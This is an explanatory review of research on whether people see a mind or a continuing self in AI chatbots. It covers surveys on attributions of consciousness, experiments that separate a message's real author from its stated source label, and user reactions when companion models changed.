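# Do people see a self in language models, and do they accept arguments from them more readily?

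## What does the question mean, and how can it be tested?

Language models are computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on vast amounts of text until they can write fluently, then set them up to hold conversations. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots each week, sometimes about politics (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Psychologists and political scientists have begun to ask what people take these programs to be, and whether that affects how people respond when a program disagrees with them.

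Suppose a man opposes his city's plan to charge drivers for entering the centre. A friend argues for the charge over dinner but doesn't persuade him. The next evening he asks a chatbot about the plan. It makes much the same points, and he is half persuaded. Perhaps he found it easier to give way with no other person present. But he had also had a day to think and was meeting the arguments for the second time, so the story is poor evidence about why his view changed.

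Two claims are relevant to a case like this. The first is that people see a self in the language model, meaning that they treat it as someone. The second is that they accept arguments more readily from a machine than from a person. Either could be true without the other. The man might accept the chatbot's arguments because he regards it as little more than a search engine, or he might see it as a companion and still resist it as he resists his friend.

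People may yield more readily to a machine because they lose no standing by conceding to it, whereas a friend would remember that they lost the argument. They may also think a machine has no interest in what they end up believing. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) suggests both explanations: people may hesitate to admit doubt to another human, and they may suspect a human of bias or an agenda. Much of this work followed *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reported that talking with a chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories.

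### What it would mean to see a self

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, such as feelings, intentions or a personality, to something that is not human. Mind attribution is the judgement that something has mental states. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a common division of those states into two dimensions. Agency covers capacities such as planning, self-control and communication. Experience covers feeling, including pain, pleasure and hunger. People can easily attribute one without the other. For example, someone can believe that a chess program plans several moves ahead without considering whether it feels anything when it loses. Freire and colleagues point out that attributing agency to a system does not imply that it has any welfare to protect.

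Seeing a self in a chatbot involves more than attributing a mental state to it. A self is one continuing subject with a point of view and concerns of its own. A user who thinks a chatbot understood a joke has attributed a mental state to it. The user has also attributed a self if they think the same subject understood yesterday's joke and cares how today's conversation goes. A survey that asks only whether chatbots can reason or feel therefore doesn't show whether people see a self in them. Whether the program really has any of these things is a separate question, since the claim concerns what people see in it.

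### Why a persuasive AI does not settle the matter

AI now wins persuasion contests against humans, but it could do so even if listeners didn't care who was arguing, so a win alone doesn't answer the question. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covering 18,978 conversations, AI systems moved attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

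This suggests that the AI had been winning because it presented more claims. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect, because participants also rated the restricted AI, which was slower and terser, as more human by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Those studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The designs differ too much for a strict comparison across the years, but the change in results as models improve suggests that the results depend more on the models than on their listeners.

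Two research groups at Stanford studied different parts of the problem. Robb Willer's team gave people policy messages written by either AI or humans, without revealing which, and found them about equally persuasive. Zakary Tormala and Louise Lu gave everyone the same message and changed only its stated author. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes the first study as a test of the message and the second as a test of the messenger.

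### Crossing the author with the label

One experiment can test both the effect of a message's real author and the effect of its source label. A source label is what researchers tell participants, truthfully or not, about who wrote or is saying something. If the researchers vary the real author and the label independently, they get four groups. The invented numbers below show each group's average shift towards the message, in points on a 0–100 scale.

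| Real author | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 6 |
| AI | 9 | 11 |

Within each column, the label is fixed, and the AI's text moves people 5 points further. This is the content effect. Within each row, the text is fixed, and the AI label adds 2 points. This is the label effect. Some experimenters only label messages truthfully, which Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025) list among the usual strategies in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* An experimenter who does this compares the 4 with the 11 and finds a gap of 7 points, but only 2 of those points come from the listener's belief that a machine is arguing.

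Truthful labels can also hide effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the human text moves people 8 points under a human label and 3 under an AI label, while the AI text moves them 13 and 8. With truthful labels, each text moves people 8 points. The experimenter reports no difference, because the AI text's 5-point advantage is cancelled by the 5 points lost to the AI label. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study of emotional support that found this kind of pattern. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but believing that an AI had replied lowered the ratings, and accurately labelled AI and human replies were rated equally.

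The label effect may also differ in size between the two rows. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, expect an AI label to weaken personal, human-sounding appeals more than it weakens the factual style that models usually use. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction, and detecting it requires all four groups.

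Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied both the actual and the stated source of relationship advice. They analysed ratings from 641 people, who were told that humans wrote the advice, that AI wrote it, or nothing about its source. On a five-point measure of quality, human-written advice averaged 3.64 under the human label and 3.52 under the AI label, while advice from GPT-4 averaged 4.13 and 3.91. The AI's advice therefore scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human advice under the same label. The AI label lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant by the study's threshold. These results are good evidence of how the advice came across, but they give no evidence about persuasion, because raters said how satisfied they would be with the advice and nobody measured whether they changed their minds.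 The AI texts were also unusual, because the model had been instructed to seem human and the researchers chose the texts that earlier readers found most human.

Researchers can keep every word of a printed message the same, but in a chat the replies depend on what the participant types, and people may type differently to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, run with Jung, in which a language model wrote the replies whether participants believed they were talking to an AI or to a person. Participants argued back less when they believed it was an AI. The system and its instructions were the same across the groups, but the conversations were not, so part of any label effect in a chat may come from differences in the conversation.

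Participants must also believe the label. When Boissin and colleagues told people they were chatting with an "expert", 21% later wrote that they suspected it was an AI.

Tomaino's experiments and those of Boissin and colleagues fill only the bottom row of the table, because a model produces the arguments under either label. The same is true of *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). Designs that hold the source constant can estimate a label effect but not the effect of the actual source, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes. The label effect is the relevant one for the claim that people yield more readily to a machine.

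### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Testing whether people yield more readily to a machine requires comparing an AI label with a human label, and the result depends on which human the label names. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) compared ChatGPT with another study participant and with an expert, and compared other AI models with a social media influencer and an advocacy group. A preference for AI over an influencer may reflect people's views of influencers as much as their views of AI. The context in which a label appears also matters. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, an AI label on Airbnb profiles lowered trust only when people thought they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles.

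Comparing an AI label with no label tests the effect of disclosure, which interests lawmakers who want AI content to carry a notice. Leaving the label off is not the same as labeling the author as human. When Gallegos and colleagues left it off, 39% of readers thought the author was human, 31% thought it was an AI, and the rest were unsure. A notice may also tell people nothing new if they are already typing to an obvious chatbot.

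Comparing a real AI with a real human, as described above, mixes the effect of content with the effect of what people guess about their partner. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person without knowing which. Those who guessed that they had faced an AI had 37% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent. This resembles a label effect, but the guesses were not assigned. Salvi and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may find it easier to concede when they think their opponent isn't human, or a well-made argument may lead them to suspect an AI. Assigning the label at random rules out the second explanation.

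### Listening, changing one's mind, and measuring the difference

Receptiveness is a person's self-reported willingness to consider, seek out or share an opposing view. Belief change is the difference between a person's ratings of a belief before and after a message or conversation. For example, Boissin and colleagues asked people how confident they were in a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, had them chat with a language model, and asked again.

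People can become more willing to listen to an argument without being persuaded by it, so a study of willingness to listen cannot substitute for a study of persuasion. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports that respectful, evidence-based counterarguments made people more open to other views, but core political beliefs did not change, according to Storyboard18's *AI boosts online political discourse quality, study finds, but caveats remain* (2025). Lu and colleagues found greater receptiveness under AI labels but claim only "preliminary evidence" of attitude change. Judgements of a message can also change while opinions on its subject do not. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that an AI label made a news article about a policy seem less accurate and the policy less interesting, but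 did not change support for the policy.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into an effect size such as Cohen's d. This is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. In the advice study by Festor and colleagues, AI texts averaged 4.02 for quality and human texts 3.58, which gives a d of 0.41. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

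A confidence interval is the range of possible true values that fit the data reasonably well. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. Gallegos and colleagues estimated that a message moved people 1.04 points less under an AI label than under a human one, with an interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Because that range includes zero, the data do not establish whether the label has an effect.

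In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would still regard as small, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) uses this test to compare an AI label with no label, and rules out effects larger than 3.7 points in either direction (d = 0.15). The choice of margin matters because the chatbot shifted opinion by about 13 points with or without the label, so a 3.7-point effect would be more than a quarter of its influence. However, the interval around the estimate was tighter, at roughly 2 points either way.

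### If there is a self, is there a stake?

People may yield to a chatbot's arguments because they think it has no stake in the outcome and because conceding to it doesn't feel like losing to somebody. Both reasons should be weaker for people who see a self in it. A self has concerns, and something with concerns normally cares how at least some arguments turn out. Anyone who sees a self in the chatbot therefore has grounds to suspect it has a stake, and would be losing to somebody by conceding.

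In Tomaino's pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many explained that an AI cannot genuinely hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. Tomaino proposes that participants saw little point in arguing with something they couldn't persuade, so they argued less and became more open to what it told them.

Still, a self and a stake in the outcome don't always go together. A judge has a self but ideally no stake in the case, while a chatbot without a self may serve a company that has a large one. People may also trust a chatbot more if it seems like someone rather than a tool, which would make them readier to accept its arguments. People who see the most self in a chatbot should change their beliefs the least if suspicion has the stronger effect, and the most if trust does. Testing this requires a study that measures, in the same people, both what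 they think the chatbot is and how far it shifts their beliefs.

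## How many people think language models have minds?

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 US residents whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences, such as feelings and sensations. A third thought it definitely could not, and the rest attributed at least some degree of experience to it. People who used ChatGPT more often attributed more experience to it. The chatbot was much weaker than those of 2026, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers have since asked other people much the same question.

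*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* asked 1,736 people across Poland to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to it. Older and better-educated people were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning people were slightly less sceptical. Given this large sample, the US majority looks unlikely to have been a fluke, although any weaknesses in the question would affect both studies.

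The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, gets much lower figures with a more direct question. In its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which began in 2021, it asks US adults whether they think any existing robots or AIs are sentient, meaning that they have experiences that feel good or bad, such as happiness or suffering. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2021 and 2023 surveys, including a supplementary 2023 survey of 1,099 adults. In 2023, 18.8% answered yes, 42.2% answered no and 39.0% were not sure.

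Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report the next round, which 1,099 US adults answered in November and December 2024. Of these, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. The change from 2023 is within sampling error, so belief in sentient AI did not visibly spread while chatbots became much more widely used.

### Where the majority comes from

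The studies that found majorities used a sliding scale and counted everyone who chose anything above the lowest point. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* used a scale from 1, meaning that ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, meaning that it clearly does. Someone who picks 5 because they can't rule the idea out counts towards the majority as much as someone who picks 95.

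The middle of such a scale is also hard to interpret. A person who answers 30 may think there is a 30% chance that ChatGPT is fully conscious, or may be certain that it is faintly conscious. Lay people also may not understand consciousness as specialists do, which Colombatto and Fleming acknowledged, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

Retellings of the result tend to leave out these qualifications. Two-thirds of participants declined to say that ChatGPT was definitely not conscious. In a University of Waterloo statement about the study, however, Colombatto said that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science reported that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans". In the philosophy paper *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically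 Innocent?*, Peters (2026) writes that a majority of participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious.

The AIMS answers from late 2024 show how much the choice of cut-off alone can change the result. Pauketat and colleagues also put the same questions to 1,510 users of Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, so the table gives both samples. The first row shows the published figures, and the other two are calculated from them.

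| Who counts as believing in sentient AI | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who said yes | 17% | 11% |
| Those who said yes, as a share of those who said yes or no | 27% | 15% |
| Everyone who did not say no | 55% | 36% |

In the national sample, fewer than one in five Americans believed that sentient AI exists, but most did not rule it out. This majority includes people who answered "not sure". That answer is poor evidence that people see a mind in a chatbot, since someone who has never thought about the matter would naturally give it too. In the same sample, 40% were not sure whether sentient AI was possible.

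Besides the difference in cut-off, the AIMS survey asked about robots and AIs in general, while the other studies asked about ChatGPT. That should have produced more agreement in AIMS, since anyone who thinks ChatGPT is sentient must also think that some AI is. But sentience is a narrower idea than consciousness. A person might think a chatbot has some kind of inner life without thinking that anything feels good or bad to it, and would then give it a few points on the scale and still answer no to the AIMS question.

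### Asking for a probability

Asking people how likely they think it is that AI has experiences avoids some of this confusion. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked this of a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults and of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Both groups read the same definition of subjective experience: the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling.

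Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a given date. The medians and means below are for systems that existed at the time of the survey. The medians for later dates show how much change both groups expected.

| | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability, 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Mean probability, 2024 | 16% | 12% |
| Median probability by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
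| Median probability by 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The public's median answer was 5%, so at least half of the public gave 5% or more. Under the rule used for the sliding scales, which counts any answer above the bottom, they all attributed some possibility of experience to AI. But so did at least half of the AI researchers, whose median was 1%. The rule's threshold is too low to measure belief, because it counts people who see only a 1% chance as believers.

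The means are well above the medians because a minority gave much higher probabilities. Fewer than a third of the public thought it at least as likely as not that AI already had subjective experience. If a third had answered 50% or more, those answers alone would have brought the mean to nearly 17%, which is higher than the mean Dreksler and colleagues found. By the same calculation, fewer than a quarter of researchers thought so.

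This upper limit is consistent with the 17% who said yes to the AIMS question later that year. The evidence therefore suggests that about one in six US adults in 2024 would say that sentient AI existed, while many more thought it possible. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites work by Ladak and Caviola (2025) in which people attributed much less sentience to AI systems than to living things.

### Thinking is easier to grant than feeling

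A general question about "mind" can hide separate opinions about intelligence and feeling. To separate the two, participants in the trust study with the sliding scale rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states. Ten represented intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, and ten represented experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt.

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) report a May 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults who turn to AI for company or support. They estimate that 27% of adults who use the internet belong to this group. Sixty per cent of respondents agreed that AI can think and reason, 42% that it makes moral judgements about right and wrong, and 36% that it cares about their well-being. Another 35% disagreed that it cares.

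Only slightly more than a third of these respondents said that AI cares about them, though one might expect them to be among the readiest to see feelings in a chatbot. The statement is an imperfect test of whether they think AI feels anything. Someone may agree that a chatbot "cares" because it asks how they slept, without thinking that it has feelings. Others may think that AI has feelings but none about them. The survey also cannot provide a figure for the general public, because Rainie and Husser left out everyone who uses AI only for work or information, or not at all.

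The distinction between thinking and feeling also matters for interpreting trends. According to the Sentience Institute, US adults saw more mind in existing AIs in 2023 than in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. It gives the capacity to think analytically as an example. People could reasonably raise that rating after watching a chatbot solve a problem, without becoming more inclined to think that it feels. The national AIMS sample of 2024 averaged 45.6 on a 100-point index of mind perception that combines thinking and feeling. An average near the middle may come from people who rate AI high on thinking and low on feeling, so it does not show that people half-believe AI is conscious.

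Still, many people think intelligence and experience are related. Most of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No task on the survey's list drew that answer from a majority of AI researchers. As chatbots take on more of this work, some people may conclude that the systems have experiences, while others may decide that the work doesn't require them. Surveys taken in 2024 can't show which reaction is more common.

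### The missing question about a self

None of these results shows how many people see one continuing self in a language model. The definition Dreksler and colleagues gave their respondents comes closest because it mentions a single point of view, but a being that had a point of view for only one reply and then ceased to exist would still fit it. Respondents to the 2023 AIMS supplement rated how self-aware language models are, but self-awareness might also last only a moment.

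Some of the mental states in the trust study involve time. Resenting something means holding on to a past wrong, and hoping means caring about what happens next. But participants rated only whether ChatGPT was capable of each state. A high rating for resentment might mean that a person sees someone who persists from one conversation to another, or that they were thinking of a flash of annoyance within a single chat. Rainie and Husser asked whether AI learns from its encounters with the user, which is closer to continuity, but a thermostat can also learn from its owner's habits.

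A question about selfhood would have to be more specific. Researchers could ask people whether the chatbot that answers today is the same subject that answered yesterday, or whether two people who talk to ChatGPT at the same moment are talking to one subject or two. They could also ask whether it matters to the chatbot how a conversation ends. The last question is the most relevant to persuasion because it concerns whether the chatbot has a stake in the outcome. A person could give ChatGPT a high score for consciousness and still think the outcome doesn't matter to it.

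### Do people see minds because they use chatbots?

Colombatto and Fleming found that heavier users attributed more experience to ChatGPT. Talking with a chatbot may lead people to think it has experiences, or people who are inclined to see minds in things may like chatbots more and so use them more. In the University of Waterloo's statement, Colombatto favoured the first explanation, saying that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that something very unlike us has a mind. But the survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The same statement lists changes within individuals as a topic for future research.

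In Rainie and Husser's survey, people who used AI more were much more likely to attribute mental qualities to it. Among those with high usage, 76% agreed that AI can think and reason and 53% that it cares about their well-being, compared with 33% and 12% of those with low usage. But heavy users may differ from light users in other ways that affect these beliefs. Among respondents under 45, 45% agreed that AI cares about them, compared with 19% of older respondents. Agreement was also higher among the least sociable respondents (46%) than among the most sociable (30%). Lonely people might use chatbots more and also be more inclined to see a mind in them, without either tendency causing the other. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* proposes unmet social needs as one likely source of such beliefs, along with the chatbot's humanlike behaviour and people's limited understanding of how it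 works.

In the two AIMS samples of 2024, people who had more exposure to AI, for example through news, films and product descriptions, tended to see more mind in it. Yet the Prolific users scored about 5 points lower than the national sample on the index of mind perception, even though they had more exposure to AI and more experience of it. Sixty-four per cent of them had held a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample. Pauketat and colleagues could not explain the gap in scores by the differences they had measured, such as age, income and politics.

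Familiarity with AI may have opposing effects, because talking with a chatbot could make it seem more like someone while knowing how it works could make it seem less so. The AI researchers' median of 1% fits this idea, since they presumably have more contact with these systems than most people do. But these surveys didn't separate use from understanding, so this is a guess. Whatever explains the gap, experiments that recruit through Prolific may draw on people who see less mind in AI than the public does.

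Perceived mind rose between 2021 and 2023, but the AIMS survey recruited a separate sample each time, so it can't show whether the people who started using chatbots were the ones who changed their views. News coverage and the technology also changed over that period, and either could also explain the rise.

Better evidence comes from assigning people to use a chatbot and following them over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers report that beliefs about AI consciousness in general shifted after four weeks of use. This suggests that the link between using chatbots and attributing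 consciousness to them is not entirely due to who chooses to use them.

But one measure fell with repeated use. Each week, participants rated how connected they felt to the chatbot, how well it understood them and whether it was aware of their thoughts and feelings. Their combined score fell by an average of 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. The score mixes what people thought of the chatbot with how they felt about talking to it, so part of the decline may be boredom. The chatbot's manner made a larger difference than the passing weeks. People who talked with versions designed to seek a relationship gave scores about 10 points higher than people whose version was designed to avoid one.

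## What makes people see a self in a language model, and do they mean it?

The way a chatbot talks affects how much people treat it as a person. But people also see intentions in cars and in shapes moving on a screen, which don't talk, so part of the explanation must be how people think about unfamiliar things in general.

### Knowledge, prediction and company

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo gave the best-known account of anthropomorphism in *On Seeing Human* (2007). They proposed that it depends on what knowledge comes to mind, how much a person needs to predict what a thing will do, and how much the person needs company.

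People know what it is like to be a person, but much less about what happens inside a dog or a computer. When they meet something unfamiliar, they start from the human case, then correct for the differences they know about. The correction will be small if they know little or are not thinking hard. Someone who reads an apology from a chatbot can easily imagine what a human writer would mean by it. They need another explanation of where the apology came from to reject that interpretation.

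The need to predict matters because a thing's behaviour is often easier to anticipate if we treat it as having intentions. If a chatbot refuses a request that it accepted yesterday, a user may decide that it is being stubborn. The need for company should make lonely people more likely to see something that is not human as a companion. That would fit the link Rainie and Husser found between being unsociable and thinking that AI cares.

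Freire and colleagues review an evolutionary explanation of why people see agents so easily. Mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator did our ancestors little harm, but overlooking a real predator could kill them, so a bias towards seeing agents helped them survive. This could explain a brief impression that something is there, but it explains less well why someone would treat a chatbot as the same friend for months.

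### Social habits without belief

Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued in the 1990s that people can treat a machine socially without believing that it has a mind. In one experiment, a computer tutored people, who then rated its performance. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used another computer or paper, as if they were being polite to it. Afterwards they denied that they would be polite to a computer. Nass and Youngme Moon concluded in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that cues such as language trigger social habits before people consider what they are dealing with. This became known as the "computers are social actors" account.

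Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original study with desktop computers and found that people no longer behaved this way (*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, 2023). She suggested that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new. If so, social reactions to chatbots may also fade. But a chatbot offers many more social cues than a desktop computer running a tutorial, so the failed replication doesn't settle how people react to them.

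Researchers sometimes call the habitual kind of anthropomorphism "mindless" and the deliberate kind "mindful", as in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024). The difference matters for persuasion because a person might feel awkward, out of habit, about conceding a point to a chatbot while quite sure that nobody is there to notice.

### From ELIZA to fluent language

Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's message for a keyword and inserted parts of the sentence into a ready-made reply. If the user mentioned her mother, the reply might be a request to hear more about her family, although nothing in the program represented what a mother is.

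Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room. Peters quotes his description of reactions to the program as "powerful delusional thinking". The secretary evidently found the conversation personal, but her request is weak evidence of delusion. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them.

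The "ELIZA effect" now means reading more understanding into a program than its workings justify. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that the impression of understanding soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with language models, and they take this as a relevant difference between the two. Freire and colleagues reply that a more convincing performance might just produce a stronger ELIZA effect.

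Fluency may be enough to create the impression of a speaker. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) points out that for most of history, open-ended, meaningful language came almost entirely from human beings. People could safely assume a mind behind the words, and they may still assume one now that machines write fluently. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that knowing the speaker is a program may not dispel the impression, just as people still see the face when they know they are looking at a cloud.

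This explains why a single reply seems to come from someone. For people to see a continuing self, later replies must also seem to come from the same someone. *AI and Consciousness* uses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's phrase "persistent interlocutor" for the feeling that there is somebody in the chatbot with a mind of its own. Chat services encourage this feeling by keeping one name and one conversation history on the screen, even though different computers may produce successive replies.

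### Telling people what a language model is

If people rely on what they know about humans because they have no other knowledge to draw on, what they hear about language models should affect what they see in them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this on 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned each person to watch no video or one of three videos under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines that predict the next word, one as tools with many uses, and one as companions. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend who truly cares. The narrator, the graphics and much of the script were the same in all three.

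Participants then rated how capable language models were of 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly capable).

| Type of capacity | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that also includes having intentions and being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as hunger | 1.14 | 1.12 |

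The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. It also appeared in a second experiment nine months later, in which 604 people rated ten of the capacities.

The finding that physiological ratings did not change depends on how the researchers grouped the items. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same data, used categories from older research that put consciousness and intentions in the same group as hunger. With those categories, the companion video raised ratings by similar amounts in every group.

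Even after the companion video, the average emotional rating was close to the bottom of the scale. The five-minute video made people slightly less dismissive of the idea that language models have feelings and intentions, but that is far from convincing them that a model is someone. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected and answered to match. Leaving out the five mentioned capacities doesn't rule this out, because people who have just heard a chatbot compared to a caring friend can guess how they are expected to rate it on the others.

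The machine video tested the idea that people anthropomorphise when they lack another explanation, by giving them one. Yet people who watched it attributed about as much mind to language models as people who watched nothing (2.80 and 2.89 on average in the earlier analysis). This may be because emotional ratings were already too low to fall much, or because many people already knew roughly what the video covered.

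Using a model's answers had some effect on how people rated it. In the second experiment, participants answered factual questions with help from an AI system whose answers were often wrong or self-contradictory. Among those who had seen the companion video, cognitive ratings were 5.83 in the group that rated the system before this task and 5.41 in a separate group that rated it afterward. Emotional ratings did not differ reliably. Participants may have decided that the system was less clever than they had thought, without changing their minds about whether it could feel.

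### Changing how the chatbot talks

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries talk to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and told all of them that it was an AI. For some participants, the chatbot had a human name and icon, wrote informally and varied its response times. Separately, they made it either warm and curious about the user or factual and task-oriented.

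On a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, people rated the version with all the human-like features 0.39 points above the version with none. Each set of features raised the rating by about 0.2 points on its own. However, the features had no significant effect on how conscious, intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was. Because the researchers changed several features at once, it's unclear from the results how much the name or the informal tone contributed.

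The full set of features raised human-likeness ratings in Brazil, Germany and the United States but had no significant effect in Egypt, India or Japan. In a preliminary study of 1,100 people, ratings were already higher in India, Egypt and four other countries (3.98 on average) than in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29). Unlike Colombatto and Fleming, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no link between how much people had used AI and how human they thought it was.

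In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues gave 2,165 US participants answers from a system, either as text alone or as text with speech. The system referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". People anthropomorphised it more when it also spoke. The choice of pronoun changed ratings of accuracy and risk in only one of the contexts tested.

Chatbots usually say "I" even when they deny being a person. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) sorted human-like features of ChatGPT's replies into 17 types, and several of its examples begin "As an AI language model, I". *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found that first-person pronouns were much more common than other claims to personhood. These pronouns may be so common that users stop noticing them, which would help explain why changing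 them had a limited effect.

What a chatbot writes about itself may matter more than its grammar. In a small Korean study summarised in *AI and Consciousness*, participants read samples of a chatbot's conversation and rated how likely it was to be conscious. Ratings were higher for passages in which it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and lower for passages that displayed knowledge. These are correlations across existing passages, so some other feature of the self-reflective ones might explain the pattern.

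Memory is harder to study in a single session, because users build up a shared history over weeks. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* reports that users of Replika, an AI companion app, say it comes to copy their slang, humour and typing errors, which makes it feel more real. Researchers have studied whether people see one continuing individual in a chatbot by looking at what happens when a company changes or withdraws it.

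### When a companion changes

In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, Replika removed a feature that let paying users have erotic conversations with their companions. Companions that had returned users' advances now told them to change the subject. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had hardly changed over the same weeks of the previous year.

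De Freitas and colleagues argue that users felt they had lost their original companion. Users angry about losing a paid feature would also write negative posts, so the number of negative posts alone can't confirm this. But users without subscriptions, who had never had the feature, also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. The company later let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version.

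In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good and to rate their expected disappointment and mourning on a 100-point scale. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing their Replika. But they expected to mourn the Replika (64) much more than a favourite brand (47), though less than a pet (75). The participants were enthusiasts recruited from Replika communities, and about half regarded their companion as a partner, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary chatbot users.

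Users also protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI restored the old model within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, did not see a new model with the same name in the same app as the same companion, and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

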